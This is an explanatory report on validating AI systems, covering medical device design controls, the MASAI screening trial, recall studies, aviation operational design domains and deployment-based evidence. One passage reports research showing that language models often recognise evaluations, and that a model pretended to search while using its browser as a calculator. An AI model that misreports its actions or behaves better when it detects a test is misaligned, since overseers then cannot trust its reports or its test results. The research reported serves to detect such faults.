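# Design validation of AI systems through deployment monitoring, user feedback and detection of operation outside validated conditions

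## What design validation is, and how much of it AI devices have had

Design validation is the step in product engineering in which a manufacturer gathers objective evidence that a finished product serves its intended use and its users' needs. Design verification is narrower and shows that the product meets its written requirements. Medical device law defines both terms exactly, and the strongest form of validation in medicine is the clinical trial.

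Most products are validated before release. This order suits AI systems poorly, because their makers keep changing them and the patients, roads or questions they encounter in use can differ from those in any test. So engineers and regulators also look to evidence from deployment: measurements on live cases, complaints and incident reports from users, and automatic checks that flag a case unlike anything the developer tested. How far such evidence can count as validation depends on what validation requires and how much of it AI products have already had when they reach the market. Medical devices are a good place to start, because their makers must follow an explicit rule and the regulator publishes at least part of the evidence.

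### From a user's need to a finished product

Design controls are the checks that a device manufacturer must build into product development. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains these controls by analogy with a building in its *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997). The example below adds some detail to the FDA's version.

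An architect starts with a user need, which is that people anywhere in the building must learn of a fire in time to leave. The architect turns this need into a design input, a requirement precise enough to check, such as a fire alarm within 50 metres of every location. The design output is the set of drawings and specifications meant to meet that requirement, with each alarm marked on the plan. Verification checks the output against the input. An inspector measures the distances and finds no point more than 50 metres from an alarm. Validation checks whether the finished building meets the original need. Someone sets off the alarms to find out whether people can hear them throughout the building. If heavy doors muffle the sound in the basement, the building fails validation even though it passed verification. The installers followed the plans, but the requirement was at fault because it specified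 distance and not loudness.

Software that reads medical scans can fail in the same way. It may find 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of test images, as its developer required, and still be of little help to a clinic whose scanner produces different images or whose radiologists ignore its marks. In the FDA training slides *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal describes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device".

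Once the design works, design transfer turns it into production specifications that a factory can meet repeatedly. Under change control, the manufacturer must review, verify and, where appropriate, validate every later change before putting it into effect. This duty lasts as long as the product is on the market, so retraining an AI model counts as a design change.

Validation has to resemble real use, and the FDA guidance gives examples of what goes wrong when it does not. Some manufacturers had their best assembly workers build the test units, which hid problems in the ordinary manufacturing process. Carrying a unit to the test site in an engineer's briefcase leaves its packaging untested. One small firm showed a new design to several surgeons, who thought it was terrific, but nobody asked the operating-room nurses until the final review. The nurses were the main users, and they disliked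 some of its features. Such mistakes are common. Vernon (2020), in *Design Controls*, counted 51 citations by FDA inspectors for design validation in fiscal year 2019, second only to the 54 for design changes. The most common validation failing concerned user needs and intended uses.

### The rule that validation comes before release

Congress gave FDA authority over product design in 1990, after findings that faulty design accounted for a significant proportion of device recalls. One study that Tartal cites estimated that adequate design controls might have prevented 44 percent of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Design controls took effect in 1997. On 2 February 2026 a new regulation replaced the 1997 text. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers (FDA, 2024), so clauses of the standard now bind companies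 that sell devices in the United States. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) applies the design clauses to all devices in the two higher risk classes and, in the lowest class, to a short list of products and any device automated with software.

Clause 7.3.7 of the standard requires the manufacturer to write a validation plan with methods, acceptance criteria and, as appropriate, statistical techniques with a reason for the sample size. The manufacturer must test representative product, meaning initial production units or their equivalents, carry out any clinical or performance evaluation the law requires, and complete validation before release. The old US paragraph on validation, which this clause replaces, required testing under actual or simulated conditions of use but set no deadline. Trials are possible because a device in clinical evaluation does not count as released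 (ISO, 2017, a handbook that reprints the standard). Patients may therefore encounter a device before it is validated, but only in a study.

A manufacturer of a regulated device therefore cannot sell it first and rely on buyers for the first proof that it is useful. Monitoring can still extend validation by testing an assumption that no one could test in advance. In FDA's building analogy, engineers validate the roof's strength by analysis, "subject to possible confirmation during a subsequent severe storm". Monitoring can also supply evidence for a change, such as a new software version or a new group of patients, which the manufacturer must then validate before putting it into effect. The clause does not let monitoring simply replace validation before release, although FDA is now considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release for generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring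 afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The rule covers only medical devices and does not apply to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

The clause also does not require a clinical trial for every product. Many devices can satisfy it with simulated use, analysis and the scientific literature.

### What a trial supplies: MASAI

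The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial ran inside Sweden's public breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the AI arm, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

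Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading. They had chosen the rate of interval cancers as the main outcome in advance. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive. The researchers had also set a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent in advance, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent above that of standard reading.

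It passed, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, and the upper end is just under the permitted 1.20. The data fit anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 with AI, 93 without) but claims more than the statistics support. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the 12 percent reduction nonsignificant. The finding is still valuable to a health service because Lund University also reports a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading work.

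This conclusion depends on each part of the trial's design. Without the control group, nobody could tell whether the software, the radiologists or chance in those years had produced the rate of 1.55 per 1,000. The protocol fixed the outcome and margin in advance, so the researchers could not later pick the most flattering of the many measures they recorded. The population and comparison are also known. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, the median age in the trial was about 54, and the comparison was double reading. A screening programme in which one radiologist reads each image can therefore see that MASAI's comparison differs somewhat from the one it needs.

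The trial also validated an entire arrangement of software, radiologists and a rule for dividing the work, which is what a hospital would adopt. This strength is also a limitation, because the software changed during the nearly five years between first enrolment and final results. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective comparison on Norwegian screening data, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but in MASAI the top score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so a new way of scoring changes the arrangement that the trial tested.

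### Reading the numbers

The basic measures of accuracy all depend on ground truth, the correct answer for a case, which someone must establish independently of the system's output. In MASAI, ground truth came from further assessment for the women the clinic called back. For everyone else, the researchers had to wait about two years and count the cancers that appeared.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects. The European panel gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. The AI arm also had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, which makes 7.95 cancers in all, and 6.4 divided by 7.95 is 80.5 percent, the sensitivity that Gommers and colleagues report. Standard reading had a sensitivity of 73.8 percent, a statistically significant difference. This difference deserves some caution because sensitivity also rises when a programme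 detects more cancers that would never have done harm, which is a good reason to have made interval cancers the main outcome. The panel nevertheless considers the extra detections a genuine benefit, since they were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

Specificity, the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative, was 98.5 percent in both arms. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and it matters most to a woman who has just been called back. At 98.5 percent specificity, about 15 women in every 1,000 receive a false alarm. The programme finds cancer in another 6.4, so the positive predictive value in the AI arm works out to about 30 percent.

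The positive predictive value depends on both the software and the population. If a clinic used the same arrangement, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, on women among whom cancer is a tenth as common, it would get 0.64 true detections and still about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. The positive predictive value would drop to roughly 4 percent. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data on which its developer built or tested it. Other shifts, such as a new make of scanner, can also lower sensitivity and specificity.

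### How rarely AI devices have had such evidence

Trials like MASAI are very much the exception. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, went through FDA's public decision summaries for all 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared up to July 2023. Only 368 of the summaries reported a study design at all, and 6 of those 368 described a randomised trial. Three of the 691 reported outcomes for patients, such as survival. Even the elementary measures were mostly absent: 24 percent of summaries gave sensitivity, 22 percent specificity and 6 percent positive predictive value. Where a summary stated the sample size, the median was 300. (The team also counted adverse-event reports after release, and found them for only 36 devices.)

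The route to market explains much of this. Of the 691 devices, 668 went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The pathway does not require a prospective test on people, and the older product may never have had one either.

A later count suggests that testing on patient outcomes has not become more common as more devices have been cleared. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, extended the list to December 2025 and looked for registered trials. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and for 28 of those 34 the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the same number as in the earlier count, although the two teams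 searched different records. As an example of the risk, they cite Epic's sepsis warning system, widely used in American hospitals, which missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients.

Both counts probably understate the evidence. Manufacturers keep their own validation records, and public summaries need not include them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA's summary pages, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university ran after clearance. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can use only the evidence available to it.

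### Missing validation and recalls

Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product already on the market, offer some evidence on whether the validation gap does harm. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. About 43 percent of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were uncommon, this odds ratio means that such devices were very roughly two to three times as likely to be recalled as devices with reported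 validation.

The study cannot show that validation would have prevented those recalls, because nobody assigned devices to validation at random, and the companies and products that went without it differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices and had 92 percent of the recalls. Their odds ratio was 5.9, larger than the one for missing validation. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for how widely each product was used or whether it contained hardware. A product with more users has more chances for someone to notice a fault, and hardware can break for reasons unrelated to AI.

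*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and modelled the time to recall. Products that combined software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45, meaning that at any given time their risk of recall was more than four times that of software alone. In the raw figures, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, against 2.6 percent of those with one. The difference shrank after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problem, the modelled one-year risk of recall was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Devices with missing information about a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe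 this as an increased likelihood of recall, because they had set a lenient threshold of 80 percent probability. It remains plausible that weak validation lets faults through to patients, but neither study can estimate how many recalls better validation would have prevented.

### Why more testing before release would not be enough

Suppose every AI device had its own MASAI. Two difficulties would remain.

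A trial tests a device with particular patients, equipment, staff and software, and any of these can change after the trial ends while the device's certification stays the same. Hospitals replace scanners, a screening programme starts inviting younger women, radiologists come to rely on the software more than they did in the trial, and the developer releases a new version. Repeating a five-year trial after each change is not feasible.

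The other difficulty is the range of possible inputs. Mammography software receives one kind of image and returns a score, so a few thousand examinations can represent its work fairly well. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that generative systems accept open-ended requests, perform many tasks and can answer similar inputs differently. Even for a narrow product, a sample can miss uncommon failures. A system that fails on one case in a hundred has about a one in twenty chance of handling 300 randomly chosen cases, the median sample in Lin and colleagues' survey, without a failure. That calculation assumes the tester can sample at random from the cases the system will receive. This isn't possible for a system that takes free text, because there is no list of future requests to sample from, and people start asking for different things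 once they learn what the system can do.

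## Stating the conditions for which a system is validated

A test result holds for the conditions of the test, so a developer who relies on it has to write those conditions down. This statement, called the validated envelope, lists the users, inputs, setting and configuration for which there is evidence that the system works. Out-of-envelope operation is use under any other conditions, where the system may still work but has not been shown to.

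A hypothetical triage tool for chest X-rays moves scans that may show a certain urgent finding to the front of the radiologists' queue. Its developer validated it on frontal views of adults at four hospitals. It receives 200 scans a day, of which 10 (5 percent) show the finding. At a sensitivity of 0.90, it flags 9 of those 10. At a specificity of 0.90, it also flags 19 of the 190 without it. The radiologists therefore get 28 flagged scans a day, and about a third of the flags are correct.

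The intended use, to help radiologists reach urgent cases sooner, includes none of these limits, so a buyer could reasonably assume that it covers children, side views and a fifth hospital. To turn it into an envelope, the developer has to name the parameters that matter, give each one a range, show that the test data cover the ranges and their combinations, and write the result in a form that software can check. Aviation has worked out these steps in unusual detail.

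### Naming parameters and setting ranges

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control and related work. A company starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including scenarios where the system performs poorly. The company uses this to define an operational domain, the conditions under which the whole system should work. It then refines these into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine learning component. An ODD is a written list of operating conditions with a range for each. In the car industry, where the term originated, an ODD usually covers an entire driving system.

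EASA separates the two levels because a component may need tighter limits than the aircraft. For example, an aircraft may be able to fly at night even though its camera software was trained only on daytime images. The component also needs parameters that would not be listed for an aircraft, such as image contrast or blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on others, so the company has to record these dependencies too. Experts in the system and in the component then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies for mistakes and omissions.

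This leaves a lot to judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a specification for the component. The experts may also not know which parameters affect the output of a model that has learned its own patterns from the data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Few people would think to include snow in the ODD of such a system, and a test set in which the bears also stood in snow would not have revealed the fault.

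### Writing a range that software can check

Torens, Gupta and colleagues turned an ODD into working code in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. Their example was a drone at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with a camera and software that detects people on a landing spot. The ODD limited altitude to 20 to 50 metres, speed to 0 to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll to within 10 degrees of level. The team had recorded the training images under these conditions. People look too small from higher up and too large from lower down, and tilting the drone changes the perspective.

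An engineer enters the ranges in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. The file can also hold warning bounds, which were 25 and 45 metres for altitude. A script then converts each bound into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. A trigger is a condition that produces an alert when it becomes true, such as an altitude below the lower bound.

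Matching the words in the ODD to the data the drone records is awkward. Its flight software produces dozens of log files, and an engineer has to work out by hand which field in which file corresponds to "altitude". That field gives millimetres above sea level, whereas the ODD gives metres above the ground. In the specification that Torens and colleagues print, the limits of 20 and 50 become 200 and 230, so the ground was presumably 180 metres above sea level. At an airfield by the coast, the same numbers would be wrong, and the monitor would enforce an envelope that nobody had validated.

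The monitor flagged an altitude violation in the log of a real test flight, and the method worked on simulated flights that deliberately went outside the ranges. These tests support the translation into code but provide little evidence on whether the four ranges are the right ones. The team left out time of day and image brightness, which it acknowledges belong in the ODD, so a drone hovering level at 30 metres in near darkness would pass every check.

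Other conditions, such as "cloudiness" or "urban environment", are hard to measure because no single sensor reports them. Sensors can also fail. Torens and colleagues conclude that if the drone's sensors cannot determine some part of the ODD, nobody can safely use the machine learning component. A second model could estimate the missing parameter, for instance by detecting fog in the camera image, but the National Academies point out that such a detector will also make errors.

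### Covering the combinations

The developer also needs test data from the whole stated domain. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and counting the data points in each, but the number of boxes makes this difficult.

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool distinguishes five age bands, two sexes, three makes of scanner, and two patient positions (standing and lying down). With four hospitals, this makes 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 240 combinations. If each hospital owns only one make of scanner, only 80 of these can occur. A test set of 300 scans, the median that Lin and colleagues found for cleared AI devices, would then average fewer than four scans per combination. At the usual rate of 5 percent, about 15 of the 300 scans would show the finding, so at least 65 of the 80 combinations would have no such scan on which to check sensitivity. Adding four more parameters with three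 values each would increase the 80 combinations to 6,480.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, made such a count for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. It has five parameters. The team divided the height difference between the aircraft into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the two aircraft are closest into 60. The fifth parameter, the system's previous advice, can take nine values, which gives 55,296,000 combinations in total.

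The team then reduced the number of combinations to 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000. It treated the previous advice as a single value, because that variable is used to keep the advice consistent, not to describe the positions of the aircraft. It also fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in all the scenarios.

In the second step, the team removed encounters that could not become dangerous in time. An aircraft can climb or descend at most about 53 feet per second, so in the *t* seconds before the closest point it can close a vertical gap of at most 53*t* feet. A vertical distance under 100 feet counts as a near collision, so the team removed encounters with a height difference above 100 + 53*t* feet. Ten seconds before the closest point, this limit is about 630 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which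 left 76,416 combinations.

The team checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations against this list. The rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4 percent, and 2,001 of the 76,416, or 2.6 percent. These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but they show that a large data set can still leave most conditions untested. The occupied combinations among the 192,000 held about 300 rows each on average, and the rest held none. The method also lists the empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. The developer of the X-ray tool could draw up a similar list but would have to wait for patients who matched the empty combinations.

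A regulator should check the reasons for leaving combinations out before looking at the final percentage, because the argument for complete coverage depends on them. The first step removed 99.7 percent of the combinations, partly by assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Real aircraft also climb and descend, so the resulting evidence supports only an envelope limited to level flight by the other aircraft. The rule about aircraft moving apart also seems to exclude too many combinations. Two aircraft 40 feet apart and separating at 2 feet per second will be only 60 feet apart ten seconds later, which is a near collision by the team's own threshold. Yet Stefani and colleagues state that their method discards no safety-relevant combination.

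A combination also counts as covered as soon as one data point falls into it, whether or not the system gave good advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. EASA also asks for representative data, meaning data in about the same proportions as in real use. Coverage and representativeness can conflict. A test set with equal numbers in every combination would over-represent rare patients, and the average sensitivity measured on it could differ from the sensitivity at the four hospitals.

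For images, even a full grid leaves out most of the variation, because its boxes describe the patient and the scanner but not the millions of possible pixel patterns. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in a picture. The National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, so safety depends on the assumption that the model behaves smoothly between the examples it has seen. They add that a system in the open world will encounter new things even within its domain. For example, an adult with a new type of implant who has a frontal X-ray at one of the four hospitals meets every written condition, even though the test included no such patient.

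### The configuration belongs in the envelope

The envelope has to specify the configuration that the developer tested as well as the conditions around the system. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, and the agency does not yet accept systems that keep learning in service. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) likewise recommends that early machine learning models in aircraft stay fixed and operate within a defined ODD. The conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) treats configuration control as part of the assurance of an AI system and warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates.

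An envelope for the X-ray tool could look like this:

| Condition | Validated range | Where software can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 18 or over | Patient record |
| View | Frontal | Label in the image file |
| Site | The four hospitals in the study | Address of the sending system |
| Scanner | Models and software versions in the study | Label in the image file |
| AI model | The version and alert threshold in the study | The tool's own log |
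| Use of the result | Reordering the queue; a radiologist still reads every scan | Nowhere directly |

Software can check the first five rows for each scan, as long as the labels are right. The condition in the last row is the easiest to break. If the radiologists come to trust the tool and only glance at scans it hasn't flagged, the hospital is using it outside the validated conditions, and no field in any file records the change.

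For a product built on a language model, the configuration also includes the prompt (the standing instructions that the developer adds to every request) and any connected tools, such as a search engine or a patient database. Much of this may be outside the control of the company that did the validation. Suppose a hospital validates an assistant that drafts discharge letters using a model it reaches through a supplier's online service. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps its name, every new letter comes from a configuration the hospital has not tested, even though the hospital has changed nothing and its patients are the same. The new model may well be better on average and still be worse at drafting discharge letters. The hospital can notice the change only if its envelope names an exact version and the supplier reports which version is running. It also needs some control over when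 updates take effect.

### Assistants with no bounded use

A general-purpose assistant has no intended use narrow enough to start from, and nobody can set parameter ranges for "anything a person might type". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the most advanced AI models are hard to define as regulated products and that their possible harms are deeply uncertain. They contrast this with drug regulation, where the product is an identifiable molecule and regulators mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, a common risk with established ways to measure it.

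One response is to validate each application separately. The hospital with the discharge letters can name its users, documents, languages and model version, and its doctors can check a sample of the letters. EASA appears to be moving in this direction with the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which it published for comment in June 2026. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft, the proposed issue covers only systems built for specific jobs and would allow off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on how critical their function is. Separate validation takes a lot of work, because a thousand applications of one model need a thousand validations, and a new version of the model reopens all of them. It also leaves out the person who opens the chatbot directly and asks about a rash, because there is no application to validate.

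A developer could instead restrict the assistant to tested tasks and have it decline all others, but this would remove much of the value of a general-purpose product. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because software must classify each request and many requests fit two categories. For example, a request to clarify the wording of a medication schedule is an editing task, but a mistake could change the dose.

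The easiest approach is to list excluded uses, for example in the terms of service. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, which is sensible when the permitted uses are also documented. For a general-purpose assistant, an exclusion list makes every unlisted use seem approved, although the developer has evidence for only a few of them. Many users will also never read the list.

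Only the first of these options produces evidence that the system works for a particular use. Restrictions and exclusions are still useful where a mistake would be serious, because they reduce the number of uses that need such evidence. For everything else, the developer can publish the uses it has tested, with the model version and the results, and state that the rest are unvalidated.

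## Using deployment itself as the trial

A developer can use evidence from real cases to fill gaps in the range of conditions for which a system has been validated. Study designs differ mainly in how much people rely on the system's output while its quality is still in doubt. They range from a developer replaying old cases, where nobody relies on the output, to a health service releasing the system to randomly chosen clinics, where patients' care depends on it. The riskier designs can provide evidence that the safer ones cannot, such as how doctors react to the output.

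### Replaying past cases

Before the X-ray tool goes to a fifth hospital, its developer can run it on that hospital's scans from last year and compare its flags with the diagnoses doctors eventually reached. This shows whether the tool is as accurate with the new hospital's patients and scanners as it was at the first four. Running the old and new versions on the same scans also shows what an update changes.

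For a sensitivity near 0.90, an estimate from *n* scans that show the finding has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*). The margin falls to 5 percentage points when *n* is about 140. Only 5 percent of scans show the finding, so the developer needs about 2,800 scans, or two weeks of traffic at 200 a day. A margin of 2 points takes about 860 positive scans and 12 weeks. Each group of interest needs its own 140 positive scans for a 5-point margin. If one make of scanner produces a tenth of the images, an estimate for that make takes 20 weeks of traffic. A hospital archive usually covers years, so replaying its scans can supply enough positives without the wait.

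In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) propose such a test at every hospital before a diagnostic or prognostic device goes into use there. The test is meant to catch what they call institutional shift, the distribution shift that comes from moving a model to a new institution. Their example is a commercial model that predicts sepsis from patient records. Its makers developed it on data from three health systems, and later studies found that its performance differed substantially between hospitals. At the time of those studies, a hospital could adjust little except the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, and it does not adapt the model to local patients.

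The sepsis model also shows how a replay can make a system look more useful than it is. The model seems to have used orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input. A doctor who orders such a drug may already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order may be correct but useless. A fair replay gives the model only the data that existed at the moment of prediction, and counts an alert as useful only if it came before the doctors acted.

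Old records are also weak evidence because they contain a correct answer only where somebody looked for one. If doctors sent a patient home without further tests and the patient never returned, the record shows no disease. A model that flagged this patient would appear to have raised a false alarm even if it was right. Hellmeier and colleagues accept that their approach works only where a hospital can obtain ground truth with reasonable effort.

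OpenAI has applied the same idea to ChatGPT, using a method described in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Its researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details, and have a candidate model write a new reply in place of the original. Another model then grades the new replies for faults such as deceiving the user, so the researchers can compare the candidate's rate of each fault with that of earlier models. One unexpected fault they found was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

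Real conversations are useful here partly because language models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from test sets and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates how well it will behave with users. Even the possibility of this weakens the evidence, because a good result may reflect the model recognising the test rather than how it normally behaves. Past conversations contain fewer signs of a test because real people wrote them for real purposes.

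Replay still covers only the next reply. The person in the old conversation responded to the old model, so nobody can know what they would have typed after reading the new answer, or whether they would have acted on it. If the system sends emails or edits files, the developer also has to simulate the results of those actions, and an unrealistic simulation can reveal to the system that it is being tested.

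### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases, and its developer records the outputs without letting anyone act on them. The X-ray tool would score each scan as it arrived while the radiologists worked through the queue in their usual order. The team would then compare the tool's flags with the radiologists' reports. They would also compare how long each urgent scan waited with how long it would have waited if the tool had moved it forward.

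Live operation reveals faults that don't show up in tests on a tidy archive. The hospital's network may deliver some images too late to be worth flagging, a technician may label side views as frontal, or the patients may differ from last year's. Shadow deployment can also catch a mismatch between two pieces of software, like the one that could have given the German drone its altitude limits in the wrong units.

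Suppose two weeks of shadow operation produce 2,800 scans, of which 140 show the finding, and the tool flags 118 of these. Its measured sensitivity is 84 percent, with an interval from about 78 to 90 percent. The developer can argue that the tool still achieves the promised 90 percent, and the hospital can argue that sensitivity has fallen 12 points to 78 percent. The data are consistent with both claims, so it is wise to agree beforehand on the lowest acceptable sensitivity and to run the test long enough to determine whether the tool reaches it.

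The radiologists' reports are not perfect ground truth either. When the tool flags a scan that a radiologist has called clear, a second radiologist should review it. The hospital also needs to recheck a random sample of the scans on which the tool and the radiologist agreed, because rechecking only disagreements will never find the cases that both missed.

A shadow deployment poses little risk to patients beyond the extra handling of their data. But the tool may flag a collapsed lung in a scan that will wait two hours in the queue, and the study's rules keep that flag from the radiologists. A hospital should decide before the study starts whether someone will look at the flags after a short delay and step in.

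Shadow deployment provides no evidence on how people respond to a system's output, because nobody sees it. Radiologists might ignore the flags, or they might come to trust them and hurry through everything else. Conversational systems pose a more basic problem, because what a person says depends on what they were just asked. Suppose an assistant shadows a nurse who is taking a patient's history by text message. The patient answers the nurse's questions, not the assistant's. The assistant might have asked about chest pain at the start, but the nurse didn't, so the patient's answer was never recorded and the comparison is no longer valid after the first turn or two.

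The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA for examples of when shadow-mode results are reliable enough to support a device's review. Such results could reasonably support a claim about the accuracy of single outputs, such as flags on scans. The Chamber also mentions evidence of "clinical workflow fit", but for this, shadow operation can show only that the output arrives in time and in the right place.

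### Staged release with human review

In a staged release, only a few people use the output at first, and someone checks it. A hospital might let an AI assistant draft discharge letters on one ward, with a doctor correcting each letter before it goes out. The hospital mainly compares the drafts with the corrected letters, and more wards join at each stage only if the results meet limits it set in advance.

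This design reveals faults that arise from how people use the system. Doctors may paste in notes in a format the developer never tried, or use the assistant for referral letters because it is convenient. Their corrections also provide data with little extra effort, but they undercount errors. A doctor reading a fluent draft may not notice a missing drug, even though the same doctor would have gone through the drug list when writing from scratch. The hospital can estimate how many errors doctors miss by giving some letters to a second doctor who works from the full record. It could also plant a few drafts with known mistakes, as long as it removes them before they reach a patient.

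Evidence from a stage in which a reviewer checks the assistant's output applies to the assistant and reviewer together. If the hospital later drops the review to save money, the assistant will be operating outside its validated conditions, however good the earlier results were.

Staged release also makes it possible to look for rare, serious harm. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate after *n* uses without harm.

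| Uses without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Time at 200 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 years |

The median test in the FDA's public summaries is large enough for only the first row, and few pre-release studies are large enough for the third. A hospital that wants to rule out a serious harm rate of 1 in 10,000 uses will therefore almost certainly have to gather the evidence while the system is in use.

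The calculation assumes that someone notices every serious harm. If the hospital learns of only half of them, the true bound is twice as high. The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and that the system does not change. Strictly, a new model version restarts the count, unless the developer can argue that the update does not affect the kind of harm in question. One harmful event raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital then needs about 47,000 uses to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

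By the same arithmetic, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of serious harms in 30,000 uses is three. For every row of the table, the hospital finds out how dangerous the system is only because patients get hurt. A doctor who reviews the system's output can prevent some of these harms and still record the errors, which is the best reason to keep reviewers in the early stages even when they slow everyone down.

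### Comparing places with and without the system

To tell whether a system made anything better, a health service needs to know what would have happened without it, because a low rate of harm in a staged release does not show improvement. The simplest approach is to compare sites. Suppose urgent scans at one hospital waited an average of 60 minutes before it had the X-ray tool and 40 minutes afterwards. At a second hospital without the tool, the average wait fell from 58 to 50 minutes over the same months, perhaps because both hospitals had a quiet spring. The first hospital improved by 20 minutes and the second by 8, so the tool's estimated effect is a reduction of 12 minutes.

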